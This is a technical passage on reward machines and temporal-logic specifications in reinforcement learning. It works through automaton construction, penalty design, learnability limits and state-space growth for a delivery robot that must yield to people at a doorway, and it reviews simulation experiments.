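| parcel, must wait | – | – | parcel, free | violated | delivered |

An empty drop-off counts as a violation, as in the formula ¬delivered W parcel. The reward is 1 on reaching "delivered" and 0 otherwise. The proposition "close" has no column because the rule about staying close needs a timer, which would add states.

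Strictly, δᵤ needs an entry for every set of propositions in each non-terminal state. Six propositions form 64 sets, so the four non-terminal states need 256 entries. The table covers them if we add two conventions. First, the parcel and waiting parts of the state change independently when events coincide. Second, "cleared" overrides "conflict" and "inside" when they occur at the same step, as in the yielding formula.

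The run in which the robot waits passes through the machine as follows.

| What happens | True | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot collects the parcel | parcel | parcel, free | 0 |
| A person heads for the doorway | conflict | parcel, must wait | 0 |
| The person walks through | none | parcel, must wait | 0 |
| The person leaves the doorway | cleared | parcel, free | 0 |
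| The robot enters | inside | parcel, free | 0 |
| It makes the drop-off | delivered | delivered | 1 |

If the robot cuts in, the machine receives "inside" while in "parcel, must wait", and the run ends in "violated" without a reward. If someone heads for the doorway after the robot has gone through, the machine returns to "parcel, must wait", but the robot can still deliver from there and has to yield only if it turns back.

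### Why ordinary learning works on the product

If ⟨s, u⟩ stands for world state s paired with machine state u, the product's transition probabilities come directly from the original ones:

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The next machine state depends only on the current machine state u and the labels of the current step, so the product's transitions and reward are both Markovian. Toro Icarte and colleagues also observe that every policy has the same expected return in the product as with the machine running alongside the original model.

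The construction assumes that s, a and s′ determine the labels. In the doorway example, the state must therefore include people's identities, because "cleared" refers to a particular person. The result also assumes that the robot observes the full state. If it sees only laser scans, adding u to its input is not enough to make the problem Markovian.

Q-learning is the simplest algorithm that works on the product. It keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in ⟨s, u⟩ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step with reward r, it updates the estimate:

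q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)],

where γ is the discount factor, α is a learning rate and the maximum is over all next actions a′. If the step ends the run, the target is just r.

### Reusing one experience in every machine state

The algorithm has the machine's table, so it can also compute what the same movement would have led to in other machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the results counterfactual experiences. Suppose the robot has the parcel and drives into the doorway while a woman stands two metres away. She has already come through, so the machine stays in "parcel, free". In either "must wait" state, the same movement would have led to "violated". One real step therefore gives four updates, and the robot learns the penalty for cutting in front of someone without actually doing so.

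Reusing experience from one machine state in another is legitimate because the probability of moving from s to s′ does not depend on the machine's state. With people, this independence holds only if s is detailed enough. A woman who has just seen the robot wait for her may walk on more confidently than one who hasn't. If s doesn't record what she saw, experience gathered in one machine state gives misleading predictions in another.

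With these updates, tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for every combination of s, u and a, converges to an optimal policy if the robot tries every combination infinitely often. The proof, which Toro Icarte and colleagues take from ordinary Q-learning, also requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. Crowd robots have continuous positions and speeds and use neural networks instead of a table, so the method can still be used but the guarantee no longer holds.

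The machine can also supply intermediate rewards. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ to each machine state and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward when the machine moves from state u to state u′, which provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the robot can choose the next event. With γ = 0.99, both doorway states with the parcel have potential 1, both states without it have 0.99, and the terminal states have 0. Cutting in with the parcel then brings an immediate reward of −1, which reflects the value of the lost delivery.

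A hierarchical method in the same paper can fail to find the best policy even when it stores its learned values in a table. It learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine and rewards each policy for completing its transition as fast as possible. In the paper's office grid world, the robot therefore fetches coffee from the nearest station even though another station would make the whole trip shorter.

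### The limit of finite memory

Reward machines can distinguish histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe, because finite automata recognise exactly these properties. They can handle loops, alternatives and fixed sequences but cannot keep an unbounded count.

Suppose the building's owner wants a fairness rule under which the robot may go through ahead of a person only if it has yielded more often than it has gone first. For any reward machine with six states, consider the seven histories in which the robot yields zero to six times. At least two of them must end in the same machine state, say those with two and five yields. If the robot then goes first three times in a row, it breaks the rule after two yields but not after five, yet the machine gives the same rewards in both cases. A machine with more states fails in the same way once the robot has yielded enough times.

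A designer can avoid the need for unbounded counting by setting a maximum. If the robot meets at most fifty people in a shift, a counter that stops at fifty is enough, though it adds many states to the reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues leave unbounded counting, which would need an external memory, to future work.

### When the best policy cuts in

Whether an optimal policy also obeys the yielding rule depends on the rewards.

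Suppose γ = 0.99, delivery earns 1, and the machine attaches no consequence to cutting in. If the robot waits, it delivers at step 60, which is 15 seconds into the run at four steps per second. If it cuts in, it delivers at step 40, but with a 5% chance it hits the person at step 20, which costs 0.5 and ends the run. The expected returns are

waiting: 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.547

cutting in: 0.95 × 0.99⁴⁰ − 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.615.

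The optimal policy cuts in. Five saved seconds outweigh a one-in-twenty chance of hitting somebody.

A penalty for the breach itself, at step 20, is multiplied by 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. To make waiting worth more than the breach, the penalty must exceed (0.615 − 0.547) / 0.818 = 0.083. If people keep the robot waiting until step 140 (35 seconds), waiting is worth 0.245, so the penalty must exceed 0.45. The table compares several choices.

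| What happens at the breach | Cut in | Wait, deliver at step 60 | Wait, deliver at step 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.547 | 0.245 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.547 | 0.245 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.547 | 0.245 |
| The run ends without a delivery | −0.020 | 0.547 | 0.245 |

A penalty of 0.1 is large enough on a quiet morning but too small at rush hour. The designer could instead choose a penalty of 1, which is more than any later delivery can be worth at the moment of the breach, so a deliberate breach in this task never earns a higher return than waiting, however long the wait.

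But penalties can still fail when the breach is only a risk. For example, a fast approach to the threshold might deliver at step 60 but overshoot into the doorway in 1% of runs, while a careful approach never overshoots and delivers at step 65. If the fast robot completes its delivery even in those runs, the penalty must exceed about 3.3 for the careful approach to be better. A smaller risk requires a larger penalty to make the robot avoid it.

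### Ending the run, or constraining the policy

The six-state machine ends the run when the robot breaks the rule. The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for coffee delivery does the same when the robot steps on a decoration. The robot then loses the whole delivery reward, which makes a deliberate breach worse than any wait that ends in a delivery, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

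Risky approaches can still pay. The fast approach now earns 0.99 × 0.547 = 0.542, and the careful one earns 0.520.

Termination also interacts badly with penalties that accumulate over time. If the designer adds a penalty of 0.01 per step to encourage speed, waiting until step 140 is worth about −0.51 in total, while a breach at step 20 is worth about −0.20, so the robot would break the rule to end the run. And because training never continues past a breach, the robot doesn't learn how to get out of the doorway after one.

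Constrained optimisation keeps the rule separate from the reward. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, look for the policy with the highest ordinary reward among those that satisfy an LTL formula with the highest possible probability. At the door, the robot would choose the careful approach because it never breaks the rule. Reward would matter only in choosing between policies that are equally likely to satisfy the rule. As with strict priority in a rulebook, the robot would wait forever if someone never left the doorway.

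Learning algorithms need a single number to maximise, so Shah and colleagues replace the constraint with the sum R + λV. R is the ordinary return. V rewards visits to the automaton's accepting states and, with a suitable discount setting, approximates the chance of satisfying the formula. They prove that the maximum of this sum also maximises V if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and ε is a positive gap in V between the best policies and all others. With rewards between −0.5 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must exceed 150/ε. A gap of 0.1 therefore requires a weight of more than 1,500.

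Designers rarely know the gap, so Shah and colleagues tune λ as they would an ordinary penalty. They also report that learned policies often ignore the constraint, because the reward for satisfying it arrives only after a long and precise sequence of actions. In one example, a point is supposed to visit three coloured regions repeatedly and avoid a fourth, but with the plain sum it collects the small rewards nearby instead. To fix this, they give intermediate rewards for progress around the automaton's accepting cycles.

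### No discounted reward fits every building

The doorway calculation illustrates a general problem. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed that a designer who knows the states, actions and labels, but not the transition probabilities, cannot write a discounted reward machine for "eventually reach the goal" whose optimal policies are guaranteed to be the most likely to satisfy that rule.

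In one counterexample, a quick route succeeds with probability slightly below one, and a slow route always succeeds. For any rewards and discount factor, the slow route can be made long enough that the quick one earns more. The proof doesn't depend on the reward machine having finite memory, so it also applies to rewards with unlimited memory. A small change extends the proof to safety rules.

Raising the discount factor helps in any particular building. If only the chance of delivery matters, waiting until step 60 has a higher return than cutting in when γ²⁰ exceeds 0.95, which requires γ above 0.9974. For a wait until step 140, γ must be above 0.9995. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They use one discount factor in the automaton's accepting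 states and another elsewhere. As both approach 1 at suitable rates, the value of a policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. Beyond some threshold below 1, the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. At the door, this threshold depends on how long people take. Alur and colleagues point out that in general it depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know.

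Another option is to drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. A machine that outputs 0 until the robot reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on gives a long-run average of 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The expected average therefore equals the probability of arrival. Alur and colleagues use such machines for reaching a goal and, with the rewards reversed, for safety. The drawback is that a delivery next year counts as much as one today.

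They also show that no machine that reads only labels works for "infinitely often", which a designer would need for a patrol. Three years later, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gave a translation that works for all such rules by letting the machine read the model's states and actions as well as its labels.

### How much experience is enough

A designer also wants to know when to stop training. The usual guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, a PAC algorithm outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of sampled steps N may depend on ε, δ and the size of the model, but not on the model's unknown transition probabilities.

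Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an efficient algorithm of this kind exists for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies it. Neither "F delivered" nor the yielding rule is finitary, because each covers an unlimited number of future steps.

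The counterexample needs only three states and two actions. In the doorway example, a person is blocking the robot's way, and the robot can sound a chime or flash a light. In the first building, each chime has probability p of making the person step aside permanently, and each flash has probability p of making them lock the door permanently. In the second building, the two signals have the opposite effects. If a signal has no effect, the robot can try again.

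For "eventually the way is free", the best policy succeeds with probability 1 in either building, by always using the right signal. Until the person reacts, though, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in. Any policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. The chance of seeing no reaction in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ, from which Yang and colleagues derive

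N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| Chance of a reaction per try | Tries needed when δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 16 |
| 0.01 | at least 161 |
| 0.001 | at least 1,609 |
| one in a million | at least 1.6 million |

Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for every building. The same is true of "the door is never locked" in these two buildings, because the same signal is best for both goals. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary by constructing a similar pair of models for each. They also ran several published algorithms, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues, on such problems. The number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

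A fixed horizon removes the difficulty because very rare events stop mattering. Suppose a run lasts H steps. If p is below ε/H, even the best policy frees the way with probability less than ε, so every policy is within ε of the best. If p is at least ε/H, about (H/ε) ln(1/δ) tries are enough to see a reaction with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a one-minute run requires about 11,000 steps, or 46 minutes of experience. An eight-hour shift requires about 15 days, even though the model has only three states. For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues reduce the problem to maximising a sum of rewards over finitely many steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

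Training runs with a time-out have a fixed horizon, so such guarantees can apply to them, but only for runs of that length. Discounting has a similar effect because it gives the distant future almost no weight. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that the objective defined by a simple reward machine is PAC-learnable. The designer therefore has to choose between the discounted reward, which is learnable but may favour the wrong policy, and the unbounded rule, which favours the right policy but has no such guarantee.

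### Small errors in the simulator

Unbounded safety rules are also sensitive to small errors in the model. For example, a robot must never let anyone come within 0.3 m, and it can either stay at its current waiting place or move to another one. In the simulator, the probability that someone brushes past is zero at the current place and one in a million per step at the other. In the real building, these probabilities are swapped. Alur and colleagues use a similar model to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety rules.

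Each probability differs by only one in a million between the two models. But the policy that never breaks the rule in the simulator is certain to break it eventually in the building, because even a tiny risk at each step leads to a violation if the robot waits forever. Over one hour, or 14,400 steps, the chance of a violation is only about 1.4%. Discounted rewards are also robust to such errors, since small changes in the probabilities change a policy's value only slightly.

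Extra knowledge about the environment can restore guarantees without a time limit. Some algorithms must be given the smallest non-zero transition probability, and others must be given the set of possible transitions. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) concerns a restricted class of models, those without maximal end components, which are regions where a system can remain forever under some policy. For example, a robot that may wait at a door indefinitely is in such a region.

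Nobody knows the smallest probability with which a pedestrian does something unexpected. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms nevertheless work well in practice, and suggest that realistic models may have structure that makes learning possible. At a doorway, most people react to a waiting robot within seconds, so training will include plenty of ordinary encounters, but it may not include rare ones, such as a child running back through the door for a forgotten toy.

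## How automata grow with rules, timers and people

The six-state doorway machine covers one person and leaves out the rule about staying close. A busy doorway has several people near it, and the owner also wants that rule. Adding the other people and the rule multiplies the machine's states, and translating formulas into automata can add more. With trillions of states, the convergence proof for tabular Q-learning still holds but has no practical value, because the robot can't try them all.

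### From formula to automaton

Translation programs often work in two stages, first building a nondeterministic automaton. Such an automaton may have several possible next states for the same input, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of choices ends in an accepting state. *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2019) describes a construction that needs at most 2ᵐ states for a finite-trace formula of length m.

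A reward machine has to be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each input, because it must output a reward at every step without knowing what comes later. The usual way to convert a nondeterministic automaton, subset construction, creates one state for every set of states the original automaton could be in. An automaton with k states has 2ᵏ such sets. Since k can be as large as 2ᵐ, the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

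The formula F(a ∧ Xⁿ a), where Xⁿ stands for n "next" operators in a row, shows how much the second stage can enlarge an automaton. It requires a to be true at some step and again exactly n steps later. Let a be "close" and n be 8, which is two seconds at four steps per second. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 10 states, because it can guess which step starts the pair and then count eight steps. A deterministic automaton has to store whether anyone was close at each of the last eight steps, because any step with someone close could start the pair. It needs 257 states, one for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns and one for a completed pair. No smaller deterministic automaton works, because for any two patterns some continuation completes a pair after one and not after the other. With n = 20, or five seconds, the deterministic automaton needs 1,048,577 states.

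Some formulas make the automaton grow sharply at both stages. One example is the rule that the last step of a run must have the same true propositions as some earlier step. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of propositions, but a deterministic automaton has to store which combinations have already occurred. The six doorway propositions have 64 combinations, so there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible sets of combinations to store.

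*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that even nondeterministic automata can grow doubly exponentially if every prefix of a run has to satisfy the formula. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) notes that the worst case is no better for infinite traces.

Nobody is likely to need a rule that a robot's last moment must resemble an earlier one, and ordinary rules usually translate into automata of manageable size. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the automata as often quite small in practice. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2020) also cites evidence that the doubly exponential growth tends not to occur, although translation is still the slowest part of some applications. Minimisation helps by merging states from which exactly the same continuations are acceptable, which produces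 the unique smallest deterministic automaton for the rule. MONA, a widely used translation program, builds automata for parts of a formula, combines them and minimises after each step. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, this approach was clearly better than its main rival in most cases.

The automaton for the yielding rule needs only three states for one person. It grows as people and timers are added, and this growth remains after minimisation, which distinguishes it from the worst case of translation.

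### A flag for each person, and a timer

If each person has their own copy of the yielding rule, the machine needs a flag for each person, which is on while the robot must wait for that person. With N people, the flags have 2ᴺ combinations. Tracking the parcel doubles this number, and the states "delivered" and "violated" bring the total to 2·2ᴺ + 2.

All of these states are necessary. Suppose two combinations differ only in whether the robot still owes Anna her turn. If everybody else leaves the doorway and the robot then enters, it breaks the rule only in the combination where it still owes her.

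The distance rule, G F[0,2](gap ≥ 0.8), needs a counter for each person to track consecutive measurements below 0.8 m. At quarter-second steps, the ninth such measurement breaks the rule and moves the machine to "violated", so the counter has nine permitted values, from 0 to 8. The flag and counter together have 18 combinations per person, which gives 2·18ᴺ + 2 states for N people.

| People | Yielding and delivery | With the distance rule |
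|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 650 |
| 5 | 66 | about 3.8 million |
| 10 | 2,050 | about 7 × 10¹² |

A single timer adds relatively few states. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues draw the automaton for reaching a region within a deadline. It has one state for each time step, so its size is proportional to the time limit. The large numbers in the table come from timers that run independently. For example, the person on the left may have been close for half a second and the person on the right for a second and a half, and the automaton needs a state for every such pairing.

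Measuring more often also makes the machine larger. With a measurement every eighth of a second, a two-second window contains 17 samples, and the machine for five people grows from 3.8 million states to 91 million.

### Which methods suffer

Tabular learning and programs that search the product exhaustively must both handle the full multiplied number of states. Such programs either compute a shield, which blocks actions that could break a rule, or check a finished policy.

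The automaton is only part of the difficulty, because the search must also cover the positions of the robot and the people. If we divide the floor into 100 squares, a robot and five people have 100⁶ = 10¹² possible arrangements, before the model includes anyone's speed. An exact search at this level of detail would be hopeless even without any temporal rule. Multiplying by the automaton's 3.8 million states gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

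A neural policy can read the parcel's status, plus one flag and one counter per person, instead of using the product as a table. That input is 11 numbers for five people and 21 for ten. The training program updates each flag and counter separately and calculates the reward from them. Each extra person adds two numbers to the input, but would multiply the table's size by 18.

But the policy still has to act well in every combination that can occur. Training may include many encounters where one person is waiting and many where another has been close for 1.75 seconds, but few where both are true and backing away from the second person would put the robot in the first one's path. The network may generalise correctly from the common cases, but its short input doesn't guarantee this.

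Many combinations never occur. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, measured how many product states a tabular learner visited in two small grid worlds with timed tasks. In one, a taxi collected and delivered a passenger under time constraints. The product had 127,500 states under one treatment of time and 23.4 million under another, and the learner visited 910 and 2,990 of them, respectively. Roy and colleagues explain that no policy can reach most of the others from the starting state. Some combinations are also unlikely at a doorway, where five people will rarely all stand within 0.8 m of one robot. But these counts include only states the learner happened to visit, and the robot could cut in during a rare state that the learner missed. The taxi's grid also contains no pedestrians, who might behave unexpectedly.

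### Tracking fewer people

The simplest way to shrink the machine is to track people as a group rather than individually. One flag turns on when anyone heads for the doorway and turns off when someone leaves it and nobody else is inside or on the way. One counter measures how long the nearest person has been within 0.8 m. The machine then has 38 states, however many people there are.

With a steady stream of people, the flag never turns off, and the robot can wait forever. The version with separate flags has the same problem as written, because each newcomer triggers a new duty to yield. A designer could solve it there by having the robot yield only to people who headed for the door before it arrived. The automaton must then track which of those people are still to come, and merging the flags discards that information.

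The merged flag can also switch off too early. Suppose the robot drives toward the opening and a woman stops. If somebody else then walks through from the other side and leaves, the flag switches off and the robot may enter ahead of her. The merged counter has the same problem as measuring only the gap to the nearest person, because a stream of passers-by can push the counter to its limit.

Tracking only the nearest few people keeps the automaton at 650 states for two people or 11,666 for three, whatever the size of the crowd. But the robot can then forget someone it still has to yield to. If it is tracking two people and a third comes nearer, one of the two drops off the list, and the robot loses the flag that told it to wait for that person. It makes sense to choose people by their distance from the doorway for the yielding rule and by their distance from the robot for the closeness rule.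 An extra flag for "somebody else is waiting" would make the robot too cautious rather than too bold when the list overflows, but it would also cause the same endless waiting when people arrive in a steady stream.

### Splitting, rewriting and compressing the machine

Nobody has to build the combined machine to run it. Five yielding monitors with three states each, five distance monitors with ten states each and a four-state monitor for the parcel have 69 states in total, compared with 3.8 million for the combined machine. Tracking the monitors separately keeps the neural policy's input short.

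Separate monitors give the designer less to write and store, but they don't reduce the number of joint situations, so a program that searches the product still has to combine the monitors. Separate monitors also make it easy for the robot to trade one rule against another. If each monitor subtracts its own penalty from the reward, the robot may learn to cut in ahead of one person because this shortens the time it spends close to two others.

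Another remedy is to write rules about the past. Pure-past LTL replaces "next" with "yesterday", which refers to the previous step, and "until" with "since". The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after that. The yielding rule becomes

G(inside → ¬(¬cleared S (conflict ∧ ¬inside ∧ ¬cleared))).

Whenever the robot is in the doorway, all earlier conflicts must have been cleared. A monitor needs only one bit for the "since" part. This bit is the same as the waiting flag: it turns on at a new conflict and stays on until "cleared". In general, a past formula with k temporal operators needs at most k bits, which have at most 2ᵏ combinations. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) accordingly gives a worst case that is singly exponential for past formulas and doubly exponential for future formulas.

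The saving depends on having a short past formula. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) states this condition and adds that rules naturally expressed in terms of the past often meet it. In *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) proved that each language can express some rules with exponentially shorter formulas than the other. For safety properties, they also proved that "always" followed by a past formula, the form used for the doorway above, can be exponentially shorter than a formula with future operators.

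However, rewriting a rule can't reduce the number of states that people add, because the smallest deterministic automaton depends only on which traces the rule permits, and both versions of the yielding rule permit the same ones. With five people and the parcel, the past version also needs 66 states. F(a ∧ Xⁿ a) needs 257 states for n = 8 in either language.

Symbolic representation describes the same states more compactly. A program can number 3.8 million states in binary with 22 bits instead of listing them, and 43 bits are enough for the 7 × 10¹² states with ten people. A logical formula for each bit gives its next value. Logical conditions also shorten the transition table. If each of five people has their own "conflict", "cleared" and "close", there are 18 propositions in all and 262,144 sets of them. A full table for the 64 non-terminal states of the yielding machine would have about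 17 million entries, whereas a single condition such as "person 3 has left" covers half of the sets.

The saving depends on short formulas for the bits. Zhu and colleagues found that one way of building a symbolic automaton directly, without first removing states that no trace can reach, gave a much less efficient representation. Tabular learning gains nothing, because it still has to learn a separate value for each state that the bits can describe.

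### Clocks instead of counters

A rule about seconds may not need checking every quarter-second. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi) separates the rule from a clock, a second automaton that sets the steps at which the rule's automaton reads its input. The two combine automatically into one reward machine, whose size is the product of their sizes.

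The distance rule alone needs 9⁵ + 1 = 59,050 states for five people. With a clock that ticks once a second, the rule would count up to three ticks instead of nine samples and need 3⁵ + 1 = 244 states. The clock has four states, so the combined machine has 976. But the machine ignores everything between ticks, so a robot that retreats to 0.8 m only between ticks appears to have stayed close throughout. The yielding rule can't use this clock because a robot could enter and leave the doorway within a second.

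Roy and colleagues use "clocks" in a different sense, to mean variables that rise with time and that the machine can test and reset. In their timed reward machine, the distance rule for one person has a state for "close" and a test for whether the clock has passed two seconds. The machine's diagram stays the same at any sampling rate, but the product changes because it pairs each state with the possible clock values. If M is the longest time limit and the program divides each unit of time into κ parts, c clocks have (Mκ + 1)ᶜ combinations of values. For two seconds and quarter-second steps this is 9ᶜ, the same as with counters.

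One way to handle continuous time is to group clock values that give the same result on every test in the machine. The number of groups is finite but can be large, and the taxi task with 23.4 million product states uses this grouping. A theoretical drawback of continuous time is that there may be no best policy. If a rule rewards acting at any moment strictly after a signal, and gives a larger reward for acting sooner, every delay is worse than some shorter one. With a suitable discount factor, Q-learning can still come as close to the best value as the designer wants.

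### Reward machines for signal temporal logic

A counter per person works because someone noticed that this particular rule needs only one number. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) automatically constructs the memory needed for any STL formula, including those with deeply nested operators. Earlier learning methods either restricted the formulas or gave the policy a long list of past observations.

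One approach translates the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. "Alternating" means that it can branch in two ways. At an "or", the learning algorithm chooses a branch as an extra action, and that branch must succeed. At an "and", the automaton splits into copies that must all succeed, and a copy can start with its clock at zero. For LTL, alternating automata grow only in proportion to the formula, according to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), so the computational burden shifts from the automaton's size to the number of copies running at once.

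Under the distance rule, one copy would monitor the gap for the whole run. Each close measurement would start another copy, which has two seconds to detect a gap of at least 0.8 m. The machine keeps these copies in a memory list, where each entry holds a clock value and a weight for each state of the automaton. The weights add up to 1, and when a copy splits, its weight divides equally. At each step, the reward is a constant r times the total weight in accepting states.

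The machine also treats measurements near a threshold as uncertain, so a position just inside a region counts partly as inside and partly as outside. Bozkurt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that must eventually reach the interval from 3 to 5 on a line and, after that, return within one second whenever it leaves. With r = 0.1, four observations give the following weights.

| Position | Watching | Timer running | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
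|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the first observation, the learner chooses to start the "from then on" part of the rule. The position 3.1 is 0.1 inside the boundary and counts as 60% inside. The remaining weight of 0.4 is split equally between continuing to watch and a copy with a new timer. At 5.0, exactly on the boundary, half of each weight counts as outside, so a second timer starts. The last observation is well inside, but the first timer has reached 1.2 seconds, so the weight of 0.1 still waiting on that timer is permanently lost.

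On a strict reading, the last three positions are all inside the region, so the system never left it. Staying near the edge still reduces the weight, which encourages the learner to keep a wider margin.

The policy receives the memory list along with its ordinary observations, which makes the reward Markovian. The list could grow for as long as the run lasts, so Bozkurt and colleagues limit its size, to 50 entries in their experiments, and discard new entries when it is full. The discarded weight counts as failure, so an overflow can make the machine reject a good run but not accept a bad one.

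They guarantee that a policy with an expected return of 1, the highest possible value, satisfies the formula with probability 1, but they don't guarantee the converse. In general, they claim only that the return is a lower bound on the probability of satisfaction, because the learner may choose the wrong branch at an "or". A return of 1 requires all the weight to be in accepting states at every step, so no policy can reach it on a task where the robot still has to fetch and deliver, because the robot starts in a state that isn't accepting. The theory uses different discount factors for accepting and other states, as in the 2019 method for LTL, but the experiments use 0.99 for both.

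The experiments cover five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In each, the rules depend only on x, a rescaled horizontal position. The system has to reach x > 3 and later x < −3 while keeping x between −6 and 6. A harder version adds a timer, requiring the system to bring x back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either target.

Some of the competing policies received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x. Others used a recurrent network, which learns what to keep from earlier inputs. Their reward was the STL robustness of the run so far. All methods used the same learning algorithm and trained for 400,000 steps, with five repetitions.

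Without the timer, policies with the new machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and did better than the others in every environment except one robot-arm task, where the others were competitive. Adding the timer made the other policies much worse, but those with the new machine still had satisfaction rates at or near 1. A variant without the partial weights near thresholds satisfied the rules about as often but usually with smaller margins.

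Bozkurt and colleagues report these results only as learning curves, smoothed partly by taking the highest value in a moving window, so exact differences are hard to judge. The comparison also changes both the memory and the reward. A policy with the last 500 values has the whole episode available, so missing information can't explain its failure. It may have failed because the input was long, because robustness is a poor reward, or both. Rewarding the stacked policies with the new machine's output would have helped to separate these explanations.

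None of the tasks involves people, and only one of their rules has a timer. Bozkurt and colleagues say the method's main limitation is handling many timed duties at once, which a crowd creates. At quarter-second steps, one person can have eight open timers before the robot breaks the distance rule. If each timer had its own entry, seven people close to the robot would require 56 entries, more than the 50 the list can hold. The hand-made version needs only seven counters, one per person, because only the oldest timer matters for this rule. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest storing intervals of clock values instead of single values, which could bring the automatic version closer to the hand-made one in size.

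## Training experiments in simulation

The convergence proofs for reward machines don't cover the neural networks that robots in crowds use, so only experiments can show whether temporal rules help such robots learn. Most of these experiments take place in simulation.

A convincing experiment needs a fair baseline, enough repetitions to show how much the results vary, and a count of broken rules. Average reward can't replace that count. If the doorway machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and the robot averages 0.95 without discounting, the robot may have cut in on somebody in the other 5% of runs, or just waited until time ran out without breaking a rule.

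### Early experiments

In two simulated navigation tasks, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, compared training to maximize the probability of satisfying an STL formula with training to maximize the formula's average robustness. Training on robustness gave better results on both measures, probably because robustness measures how far a failed attempt was from success.

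In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used robustness as the reward and compared it with hand-written rewards. In simulation, the robots trained on robustness learned faster and satisfied the formulas by larger margins. They also taught Baxter, a physical robot, to place toast. However, they judged all the policies by robustness, which only one group had been trained on.

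The inventors of reward machines tested them in four simulated worlds without people. They compared ordinary learning on the product of the environment and the machine with two methods that use the machine's structure. The counterfactual experiences method reuses each step as if it had happened in every machine state, and the hierarchical method learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states.

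| World | Repetitions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid: deliver coffee and mail without breaking decorations | 60 | Counterfactual experiences led to the best policies; the hierarchical method learned faster at first but ended lower |
| Crafting grid: ten tasks, such as collecting materials for a bridge | 60 | The same order, with larger gaps |
| Box of moving balls: touch certain colours in order | 20 | Counterfactual experiences again did best |
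| Cheetah-like robot: run back and forth between two points | 20 | About 9 laps with counterfactual experiences, about 6 with the hierarchical method |

All the methods, including the baseline, had access to the machine's state. The experiments therefore show that using the machine's structure speeds up learning, but they don't show that a robot trained with a machine follows rules better than one trained with an ordinary reward. In the office, the score was the average reward per step, which falls when the robot breaks a decoration or delivers slowly.

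Counterfactual experiences worked less well in a second cheetah task, where the robot had to pass a chain of points and earned its main reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method reached that point in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experiences were unreliable and needed 120 steps in some runs. They help when a movement made at one stage would have completed another, which rarely happens in a chain.

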